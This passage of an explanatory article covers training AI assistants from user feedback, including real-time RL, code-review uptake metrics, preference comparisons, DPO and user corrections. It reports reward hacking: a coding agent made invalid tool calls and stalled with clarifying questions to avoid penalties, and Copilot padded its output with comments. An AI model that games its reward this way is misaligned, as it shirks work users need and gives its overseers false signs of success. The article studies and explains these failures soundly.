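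The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so if overall use stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and dismissed far fewer. These are Cursor's own figures, and they measure only acceptance, not code quality.

### Training a coding agent every five hours

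Cursor applies a similar method to Composer, a coding agent that carries out whole requests by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a loop that can produce a new version about every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and uses these to update the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

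Cursor trains on real users partly because people are harder to simulate than the computer the agent works on. The signals include whether the agent's edits stay in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. The follow-up may also explain what was wrong, but Cursor treats it only as a negative signal.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, kept edits rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor ran the test itself and gives no starting rates or margins of error. The test also measured much the same reactions that the training rewarded, a weakness it shares with OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update.

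Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to make invalid tool calls, such as a badly formed command to read a file, because Cursor originally threw away any training example that contained one. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the agent has a 30% chance of succeeding at a hard task. Trying scores −0.4 on average, while an invalid call scores 0 because the example is thrown away. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples.

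The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits, so it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward never made asking another one worse than editing. Without a correction, the share of replies with edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring that share and changed the reward to stabilise it.

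In both cases, the agent could avoid a negative score by not doing the job. The Tab model also earns zero for showing nothing, but that makes sense because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug loses time if it does nothing useful.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to hide from real users than from simulated ones, because people trying to finish their work notice when something is wrong. This is plausible for failures that users can see. Real users would not have helped in Williams and colleagues' simulation, where users couldn't see that the booking had failed.

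Rewards that don't come directly from users can fail too. GitHub rewarded Copilot for the quality, relevance and helpfulness of its code, and an early version produced overlong suggestions padded with comments. GitHub then penalised unnecessary comments.

Few organisations could copy Cursor's loop. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy and that training needs large batches of data to make progress. A company with a few thousand conversations a month could still use the same measures to compare two versions of a prompt, if it also read some of the conversations.

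### Clicks and code changes in code review

In code review, companies can compare how developers rate a piece of advice with what they do about it. Before new code joins a company's shared codebase, a reviewer comments on lines that need work. AI systems now write many of these comments, and a developer can rate a comment, change the code, do both or do neither.

At Google, developers clicked a feedback button on about 10% of the comments from AutoCommenter, an AI code reviewer. For *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review*, Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) also compared the code that drew a comment with the final version in 6,000 cases. In half of them, AutoCommenter no longer made the comment on the final version. The researchers read 40 of the cases where the comment had disappeared and found that the developer had fixed the problem in 80%. They would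 therefore estimate that developers resolved about 40% of comments, though with only 40 cases read by hand, anything from about 33% to 45% is plausible.

About 80% of the clicks were positive by then, so roughly 8% of all comments received a positive click. At least four in five fixes therefore came without one. The clicks were still useful for finding faults. Fifteen developers independently rated about 370 comments that had already received clicks, and their ratings helped the team identify 17 guidelines that kept producing unhelpful comments. Without those guidelines, 66% of the earlier clicks would have been positive instead of 54%.

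ByteDance uses likes and dislikes only as a supplement because they are sparse. In *BitsAI-CR*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025) rely more on the "Outdated Rate", the share of automated code-review comments that developers saw and whose flagged lines they later changed. For Go code, the rate reached 26.7%, compared with 35% to 46% for human reviewers' comments. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may have changed the line for some other reason.

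*uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) describes a stricter test used at Uber. The company runs its AI reviewer five more times on the final code and counts a comment as addressed only if none of the runs produces a similar one. *Building uReview* (Bond and Ketkar, 2026) reports that by 2026 developers were addressing about 67% of comments and giving feedback on about 10%.

| Company | Comments that get feedback | Test for acting on a comment | Share acted on |
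|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 10% | The comment disappears, adjusted by a check by hand | About 40% |
| ByteDance | Few | A flagged line changes | 26.7% (Go) |
| Uber | About 10% | Five new reviews don't repeat the comment | About 67% |

The last column can't show which reviewer is best, because the tests differ. Cursor uses another test for its own code reviewer, Bugbot. An AI model judges which reported bugs the author fixed before the code was merged, and Cursor considers the result a much clearer signal than reactions to comments.

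Checking whether the relevant lines changed is the weakest of these tests. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a program that should reject any quantity of zero or less. Reformatting the line makes the review comment look resolved, although the program still accepts −3. A later change may block negative numbers but still let zero through. In artificial code histories built to study such cases, a test based on changed lines wrongly marked the problem as resolved in 72.9% of the versions where it was still present. This figure doesn't measure how often the error happens in real companies, but it is a good reason to test the code itself.

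Unchanged code can be misleading too. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) describes developers who agreed with an AI reviewer's comment but left the fix for later work. Others made the change without marking the comment as resolved, so a company that counted resolved comments would have missed those changes.

These measures also depend on a person deciding what to change. At the Japanese company GA technologies, a review assistant called Kleene can make repairs itself in automatic mode. In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) traced 190 comments that were based on the company's review rules and led to a recorded code change. Only 139 came from sessions where a developer made the decisions. Bond and Ketkar point out that AI agents will readily fix 100 trivial complaints that would frustrate an engineer. As agents write more of the code,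 a high share of addressed comments will be weaker evidence that people found them worthwhile.

### Answers that users keep but shouldn't

Even when a person does decide, their behaviour doesn't show whether a rule is right. When a ByteDance rule is usually accurate but developers seldom act on it, the company considers retiring it. In one case, the reviewer objected to an unexplained number 100 in the code. ByteDance's Go standards discourage such numbers, but the developer disliked the comment. The standard may well be too fussy, and low uptake is a good reason for its owner to reconsider it.

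The same approach could remove rules that matter. ByteDance's developers changed the flagged lines after 31.5% of comments about spelling, but after only 11.5% of comments about SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send their own commands to a database. Spelling mistakes are easy to fix, so people may correct them more often even when they matter less. Some of the SQL injection warnings may also have been false alarms, and they made up only 0.08% of all comments. Sun and colleagues don't report retiring the SQL injection rule.

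Uber shows the team that wrote a rule how often developers act on it and how they respond to it. The team can then change the rule, explain it better or insist on it. This works better for organisational norms, because the people responsible for the rule decide what low uptake means.

Acceptance is an especially poor signal for training an assistant to give warnings. Suppose an expenses assistant warns employees whenever a claim exceeds the £150 cap, and they dismiss nine in ten of the warnings. Cursor's reward for code suggestions is positive on average only when users accept more than 25% of them, so applying it here would train the assistant to stop giving these warnings.

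In the hotel example, employees' behaviour could make the wrong answer look better than the right one. An employee who is wrongly told that they can claim £180 may copy the answer into the claim, keep it there and ask nothing more. One who is correctly told about the cap may rephrase the question and then go to a manager, as the policy requires. Rewarding kept text and penalising repeated questions and escalations would therefore train the assistant to give the false answer. If finance paid the claim without noticing the mistake, the employee's behaviour would not reveal it.

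## Comparing two answers

The company learns from a thumbs-down on the hotel answer that the employee was unhappy, but not what would have been better. In a preference comparison, someone sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Suppose the assistant refuses the £180 claim in both answers, but explains how to get a manager's approval only in the second. Most people would pick the second, and the company then knows which answer to encourage as well as which to discourage.

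*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chip company NVIDIA collected comparisons between pairs of answers. Three to five annotators judged most pairs. Each annotator said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and wrote down why. Many other projects allow ties, but this one did not, because the researchers wanted annotators to look for small differences. Annotators could still say that neither answer was valid.

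### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a request $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

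If a reward model scores the refusal with the approval steps at 1.2 and the refusal without them at 0.2, the gap of 1 means the model predicts that 73% of people would prefer the version with the steps. A gap of zero would mean 50%, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

To train the reward model, the company adjusts its weights to minimise

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

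where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. If an annotator picks the version with the steps, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31. If the annotator picks the other version, it is 1.31. If three-quarters of annotators pick the version with the steps, the average loss is lowest when the gap is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

A reward model's scores are less reliable for answers that differ from the ones people compared. As OpenAI trained its summarising models harder against such a reward model, the summaries eventually got worse.

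### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They start from the result that the best model $\pi^*$ gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Dividing by some number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Solving for the reward then gives

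$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Calculating $Z(x)$ would be very expensive, because it covers every answer the model could write. But it is the same for both answers to a request, so it disappears when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. The loss that remains needs only probabilities that a language model can calculate easily:

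$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_w - r_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the winner's and the loser's log-ratio rewards, the same measure that KTO uses.

Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The update is larger when training has so far moved the model towards the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weighting can ruin the model.

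The assistant with three possible answers to the hotel question shows how this differs from a thumbs-down. An annotator now compares the two refusals and prefers the one with the approval steps. With $\beta = 0.1$, the slope of the loss at the start is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, so a learning rate of 4 raises the preferred refusal's logit by 0.20 and lowers the other's by 0.20, the same amount by which the thumbs-down lowered the rated answer's logit. The false answer's logit stays the same.

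| Answer | Before | After one thumbs-down | After one comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusal, without saying how to get approval | 80% | 74% | 76% |
| False answer: "Yes, you can claim £180" | 15% | 20% | 17% |
| Correct refusal, with the steps for getting approval | 5% | 6% | 7% |

The better refusal gains about two percentage points instead of one, and the false answer gains about two instead of five. The false answer gains only because the three probabilities have to add up to 100%. To lower its probability, someone would have to compare it with one of the refusals.

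### What a comparison removes and what it leaves in

The subtraction that removes $Z(x)$ also removes differences in how strictly raters score. A strict finance officer may score every answer a point lower than a lenient colleague would, but both can still pick the same winner. Differences between requests cancel in the same way. Employees might give a thumbs-down to any answer about an unpopular rule, but that dislike counts equally against two answers that both state the rule. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount that depends only on the request to the reward changes neither the predicted choices nor the best model to train.

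Any difference between the two answers can still affect the choice, including how long they are and how much they agree with the user. People don't always prefer longer answers, though. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found no clear difference in length between the answers people preferred and those they rejected. A judge who doesn't have the travel policy to hand may also pick whichever answer sounds more confident.

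Presentation influences even experts' judgments. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI asked professionals to compare work by AI models with work by human experts in 44 occupations, without saying which was which. OpenAI's GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Prompting it to check its files for layout and correctness raised its win rate by five percentage points. It is fair to judge formatting in a client presentation, but neat headings shouldn't help a hotel answer that gives the wrong cap.

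The order of the answers may also affect which one people prefer. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, although stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Randomising the order stops any preference for the first or second position from favouring one version of an assistant.

### Whether comparisons are more reliable than ratings

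Researchers often say that people find it easier to compare two things than to score one. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler tested this in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), after star ratings had failed in the eBay project. University students judged 800 machine translations of TED talks from German into English. One group of 16 rated each translation from 1 to 5, and another group of 14 compared translations in pairs.

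The two groups agreed among themselves about equally well, scoring 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Adjusting the ratings for how strict each person was and how much of the scale they used raised agreement to 0.28. The researchers had no similar adjustment for comparisons. Students were more consistent with themselves when comparing than when rating, but the difference was not statistically significant.

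Ratings also produced the better translation system. The original system scored 27.0 on BLEU. Training with a reward model based on ratings raised the score to 28.1, and training with one based on comparisons raised it to 27.8. The 0.3-point gap is small, and the comparison model had a disadvantage because 800 translations make only 400 pairs.

Two studies that gave both tasks to the same people found more favourable results for comparisons. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), Song, Riley and colleagues had professional translators judge the same machine translations in three ways. Choosing the better translation produced only slightly more agreement than marking errors in one translation at a time. Marking errors with both translations side by side increased agreement more.

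| Method | Agreement, Chinese to English | Agreement, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Choose the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Mark errors in two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Seeing both translations also made the translators more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, translators marked it the same way 68% of the time, up from 27%. Much of the benefit therefore came from marking errors with a second translation to check against. However, just choosing the better translation cost about two-thirds as much as marking errors one translation at a time.

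The clearest result in favour of comparisons comes from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 experts rated and compared Chinese paintings. Rankings based on comparisons matched better across experts than rankings based on ratings (0.80 against 0.70, where 1 means identical rankings). The experts made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the numbers. It tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, so it may be smaller for factual questions, such as whether an answer states the right hotel cap.

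Wang and colleagues ran the most relevant test for AI assistants, because their annotators both rated and compared the same answers. They scored the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which tests how often a model picks the better of two answers. The best model trained on ratings scored 93.0. The best model trained only on comparisons scored 92.7, and only when its training data included how strongly annotators preferred one answer to the other. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons gave 93.7.

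Comparisons picked up smaller differences than ratings did. In 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one. But the comparison data needed a lot of cleaning. Wang and colleagues discarded 10% of the tasks because annotators disagreed too widely, and a further 22% of the pairs because they had no clear winner.

Comparisons probably help mainly because they avoid differences in how people use a rating scale. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found something similar with AI reviewers, whose comparisons no longer beat their scores once the researchers had recalibrated both. If a company's finance officers each rate hundreds of answers, the company can correct for how strict each officer is. It can't do this well with only two or three judgements from each of many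 employees, so it has more to gain from comparisons in that case.

Ratings and comparisons can also contradict each other. Bansal and colleagues collected both for 500 pairs of answers and converted the ratings into choices, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4. The two methods gave the same result for 40.6% of the pairs. In most of the other pairs (45.0% of the total), one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The methods gave opposite winners in 14.2%.

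The methods agreed about 63% of the time, counting cases where one produced a tie and the other a winner as half a match. Under the same rule, one annotator's choices matched the consensus of three others 62.7% of the time. Changing the method therefore made roughly as much difference as changing the annotator.

The choice between ratings and comparisons matters more when a company tests its training. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI model's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the reward model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the improvements were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. A company that trains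 on comparisons should therefore also test the new version with a method other than comparison.

### How often judges agree

Even experienced professionals often disagree about which of two pieces of work is better. In GDPval, experts in the relevant occupation agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one chose a winner and the other called a tie. If they had picked winners at random, they would have agreed about half the time.

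Agreement rates for long research reports vary widely. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI found 55.0% agreement among experts on computer science reports, compared with 68% to 84% in three other projects they list. But they counted it as a disagreement when one expert called a tie and another picked a winner. Under a more lenient rule, their figure rose to 82.9%. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

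AI judges also agree with people less often when the two answers are close in quality. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. Its AI judge matched people's choices 46.7% of the time when its scores for the two versions were less than two points apart, and 87.0% of the time when they were more than ten points apart. Agreement may therefore fall as a company's assistant improves and gives fewer weak answers.

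AI judges are cheaper than experts, but their verdicts are no more certain. The judge built for GDPval matched the experts 66% of the time. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three other AI judges agreed with one another on 72.3% to 77.2% of GDPval comparisons. These judges may favour the same kinds of answer, so their agreement doesn't show that they would agree with a finance team.

Asking several people reduces the effect of one person's mistakes. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three experts judge each of more than 5,000 pairs of research reports and used the majority's choice. Suppose one answer in each pair is better and each expert independently spots it with probability $p$. Two experts then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If they agree 71% of the time, $p$ is about 82%, and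 a majority of three experts would be right about 92% of the time.

The real improvement would be smaller if the experts value different things. In Hwang and colleagues' study, one expert's choices mostly followed how relevant and complete the reports were, while another cared much more about whether citations supported the claims. A majority vote would hide that disagreement without settling which quality the organisation needs.

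### Asking users or trained staff

Kreutzer and colleagues point out that a user normally sees one translation and can't be expected to judge an alternative. An employee asking about a hotel bill also wants one answer. Showing two answers doubles the reading, and if they give different caps, the employee doesn't know which to trust. The employee also has a stake in the result. If both answers state the cap, disliking it doesn't affect the choice, but if one says that £180 is fine, the employee may prefer it for that reason.

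The interruption can still be acceptable. If an assistant with 300,000 conversations a year, like Salesforce's, showed two answers in 1% of them, it could collect up to 3,000 comparisons. If each took an extra minute, that would add up to 50 hours of employees' time a year. Some employees would probably pick an answer without reading both.

If trained staff compare the answers, the company chooses which requests they judge, including those that users never rate, and can give them the travel policy to check the answers against. But it has to pay for their time. Each GDPval comparison took over an hour on average. Hwang and colleagues paid experts an average of $31 an hour, and ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, so each ranking cost about $25. Comparing two short hotel answers would take only a few minutes.

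Training can also bring judges close to the standard of the people in charge. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that labellers agreed with the researchers nearly as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Customer-support staff are a useful middle case because they have to read a drafted reply anyway. Airbnb has them choose between two drafts.

Comparisons work best for choosing between two versions of an assistant. Hwang and colleagues found that an automated score matched experts' preferences better when they ranked whole systems than when they judged individual reports. Before changing a prompt, a company could ask finance officers to compare 100 pairs of answers from the old and new versions. Sixty wins for the new version would be just enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

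### When both answers are wrong

Suppose the assistant offers these two answers to the hotel question:

- "Yes, £180 is fine."
- "Yes, you can claim £180. Attach the receipt and submit the claim within 30 days."

Both answers misstate the policy, but the second is more useful and would probably win. The company would then record the request with the second answer as the winner and the first as the loser, and training would make the second answer more likely.

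The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so scores of −5 and −6 predict the same 73% preference for the higher-scored answer as scores of 1.2 and 0.2. Subtracting the scores corrects for a strict rater's harshness, but it also discards the information that both answers are unacceptable.

Allowing ties doesn't solve this, because a tie doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are bad, as Kreutzer and colleagues note. Wang and colleagues' annotators could say that neither answer was valid, but the researchers left those labels out of the data. An answer can also win without being good enough. OpenAI's labellers preferred its models' summaries to human-written ones, but gave the models' summaries a perfect overall score only 45% of the time.

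One remedy is to ask a separate question about each answer, such as "Does this follow the travel policy?" If both fail, the company can keep the pair out of preference training and investigate why. Another is to compare the assistant's answer with one that finance has already approved, much as GDPval compares AI work with a human expert's. A win is then stronger evidence that the assistant's answer is good, provided the judge puts accuracy ahead of friendliness.

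Neither remedy records why an answer won or what was wrong with it. In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts' overall choice between two reports indicated little about coverage. An automated coverage score matched that choice in only 25% of pairs, but it matched the experts' separate judgements of coverage in 58%.

Written reasons can give a human reader information that the choice alone leaves out. For the hotel claim, a note such as "both give the wrong cap, but the second is clearer" would let someone look for the mistake in the prompt or the policy page the same day. Written reasons didn't improve Wang and colleagues' reward models, though. A model trained to write out the reasons before choosing scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for one trained to give only the choice.

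## Corrections and edits

A correction is a message in which the user explains what was wrong with an answer or what it should have been. For example, an employee who gets an unhelpful answer about a £180 hotel bill can reply "You haven't said who approves this" instead of rating the answer. The reply takes a few seconds to type, and the company learns what to fix. An edit is a change the user makes directly to a text the assistant has drafted, with no explanation needed.

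People correct chatbots far more often than they rate them. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users tried again and gave some feedback in 26.5% of the messages, and 1.25% contained praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages were new attempts with feedback. This category is broad, because it includes people who only added a detail to their request. Even so, these messages are much more common than dislikes, which Hong and colleagues found in 0.16% of sessions.

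### The dispute over whether corrections help

Researchers disagree about how much a model gains from such messages. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi studied WildChat and a collection of Chatbot Arena conversations and found mixed results.

Praise was a questionable training signal. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample, according to an automated classifier, although in WildChat they were also the best written on average. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for not refusing improper requests, and some Chatbot Arena users praising it to coax it into harmful tasks. An employee who thanks the assistant for wrongly approving £180 is similarly praising it for something it should have refused.

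Liu, Zhang and Choi therefore concentrated on complaints. For each request whose answer had drawn a complaint, they had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two new answers, one from the request alone and one from the request, the original answer and the complaint. A reward model then scored both. On the Chatbot Arena data, the answer written with the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was also given the complaint, and only 19% when it wasn't.

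The researchers then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate 20,000 of these new answers. They tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions written for the purpose, and on WildBench, whose requests are longer and more complex. These are the scores for training on WildChat data:

| | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
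|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Trained on answers written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Trained on answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Mistral improved a great deal with or without the complaints, mainly because it was imitating a stronger model. Adding the complaints helped on MT-Bench and hurt on WildBench. With Chatbot Arena data, they helped Vicuna a little on MT-Bench but did not help Mistral. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model trained to guess what users leave unstated may follow those requests less closely.

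Some of the noise probably came from errors in detecting feedback. In the harder of two tests, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A current model would presumably do better.

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that corrections do help and that automated judges miss the improvement. They started with 500 hard questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and a strong model's answers to them. Another model then made four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, each with one small, known error. One version swapped a name or number, one left out an essential detail, one reversed a cause and its effect, and one inverted a condition.

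Two models then revised each faulty answer, once with a comment from a simulated user and once without. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 86.3% of the errors without a comment and 95.6% with a comment that included the fix. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, fixed 49.2% without a comment and 80.8% with one. On a smaller sample, the researchers also tried comments with less information. The examples below apply their three levels of information to a hotel answer that leaves out the approval step.

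| What the comment contains | Example | Gain, large model | Gain, small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fix | "Add that a manager can approve more" | 9.3 points | 31.6 points |
| The problem | "There's a step missing" | 6.3 points | 16.7 points |
| Only that a problem exists | "That's wrong" | 3.4 points | 10.3 points |

Telling an assistant "That's wrong" gives it about as much information as an accurate thumbs-down, and produced roughly a third of the gain that came from giving the fix. A user can therefore make a thumbs-down about three times as useful by adding a sentence that gives the fix, if the fix is correct.

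These gains all came from revising answers at the time of use, without changing the models' weights. They apply only to the answer under discussion, so the next employee to ask would get the uncorrected answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect corrections to help in training too, but they did not test this.

### Why automated judges miss repairs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues next had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the two revisions of each answer. Although the comments had led to more repairs, Gemini preferred the larger model's revision made without the comment 37.8% of the time and the one made with it 27.2% of the time, and the rest were ties.

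This isn't necessarily a mistake, because both revisions may have fixed the error and one may read better. The researchers therefore looked at the 205 cases in which only the revision with the comment had fixed it. The judge picked that revision in 54.6% of them, and in only 34% of 215 similar cases from real conversations.

When an original answer and its damaged copy differed only in the error, the judge chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. It did much worse once a model had rewritten both answers, which introduced other differences. Revisions made without a comment contained more changes of style, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge overvalued these.

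Gemini 3 Flash was also less accurate at comparing the smaller model's revisions when it couldn't have fixed the error itself. It was right 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix unaided, and 72.2% of the time on errors it could fix only with a comment. This is a problem for a company, because the corrections it needs most contain something the model doesn't know. Checking for the particular fault is safer than asking an AI model which answer is better. If the complaint was that the hotel answer didn't name the approver, someone can check whether the new answer names one.

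The reply explains much of Liu, Zhang and Choi's comparison of new answers, which a reward model judged. It is less convincing about their training results, because an AI judge scored both benchmarks and the MT-Bench scores still showed a benefit. The two papers also measure different things. A complaint can help a model repair one answer, but answers written to satisfy particular complaints may still be poor material for general training.

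The evidence from real conversations is also weaker than the evidence from artificial errors. Comments raised the share of resolved complaints from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. But "resolved" meant only that the revision did what the user had asked, as judged by an AI model that agreed poorly with a human annotator (Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For the artificial errors, kappa was 0.81, but the simulated user was always right.

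### Training on follow-up messages

For a correction to help the next employee, a company has to store it or train on it. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) describe an early attempt at training in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*. They wrote comments on 100 summaries of Reddit posts and had a model produce 20 revisions of each summary in response. A program picked the revision closest in meaning to the comment, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. The test used only 100 posts, so the gap could be due to chance.

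In 2022, only the largest models could make much use of a comment. When Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest succeeded 38.5% of the time and the next largest 8.7%. Models small enough for a company to train itself can now revise fairly well, as the Qwen3-8B results show, which has made ordinary users' messages more practical as training data.

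Jin and colleagues, who worked mostly at Meta, turn each complaint into a preference comparison:

1. An AI model finds the messages in which a user tries again and gives feedback.
2. The model in training rewrites its earlier answer, using the message.
3. A reward model scores both versions. The researchers discard any rewrite that scores below the original, along with other low-quality examples.
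4. DPO trains the model to favour the rewrite over the original.

The loss is the ordinary DPO loss, except that the model's input includes a short summary of the user's preferences with each request. An AI model writes this summary from the user's past conversations.

The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights. An AI judge with access to each user's history then compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The Llama model's win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. Training on rewrites made without the user's message raised it to 46.3%, so the messages added about six points. On two standard tests that involve no particular user, the messages added only 0.5 points (after a correction for length) and 1.2 points. That fits fairly well with Liu, Zhang and Choi's finding. The messages seem to have helped mostly by making answers suit individual users.

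The gain from step 3 depended heavily on filtering. The researchers measured a gain of 23.4 points with the filter and 2.5 without it. But the filter is an automated judge, so it may have thrown out real repairs along with the noise. Collecting feedback from many people also helped. Messages from 1,268 users produced a better model than a similar number of messages from ten users. This finding is relevant to Adobe's experience, where one person gave 30% of the ratings.

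Vague feedback can be enough to improve a model if it is accurate. In another experiment, simulated users pointed to the faulty step in a mathematical solution with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", but never gave the answer. Training on the resulting rewrites raised the model's average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8. The researchers knew which steps were faulty because people had already marked them.

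Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewrite and the reward model. They show the model the original request again, with the user's next message added as a hint. Then they calculate how likely the model would have been, with this hint, to write each word of the answer it actually gave. The training signal for the $i$-th word is

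$$A_i = \ln \frac{p_i^{\text{hint}}}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the word's probability without the hint and $p_i^{\text{hint}}$ is its probability with it. If the hint makes a word less likely, $A_i$ is negative and training lowers that word's probability. If the hint makes it more likely, training raises it.

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, and the model answers "YES, water is wet." The user complains that they asked for only yes or no. Given that complaint, the model assigns a low probability to the words after "YES", so training makes the model less likely to produce them.

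This avoids a major drawback of a thumbs-down, which lowers the probability of every word in the hotel answer, including the "£150" cap. Suppose the employee instead replies "Get to the point", and this hint cuts the probability of the first word of a long introduction from 60% to 15%. The signal for that word is $\ln(0.15/0.60)$, or −1.39. If "£150" has a probability of 90% with or without the hint, its signal is zero, so the correction does not penalise it.

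Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on all five tests. For example, its score for following instructions exactly rose from 83.9 to 85.0. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained much more on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness (37.9 to 46.1), but got worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts (9.0 to 7.8). When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained less and also got worse at the hard prompts.

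The benefit must have come from the users' messages rather than from copying the logged answers, which came from older ChatGPT models. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell by half, to 18.9.

The method quickly adapts a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 messages. When the user's preferences reversed, the model adapted to the new ones. Unrelated messages, such as a request to multiply two numbers, had almost no effect. But Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model towards breaking its rules. This is a risk when a whole company shares an assistant, because one determined employee could easily send 50 messages.

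### Three kinds of training data from one edit

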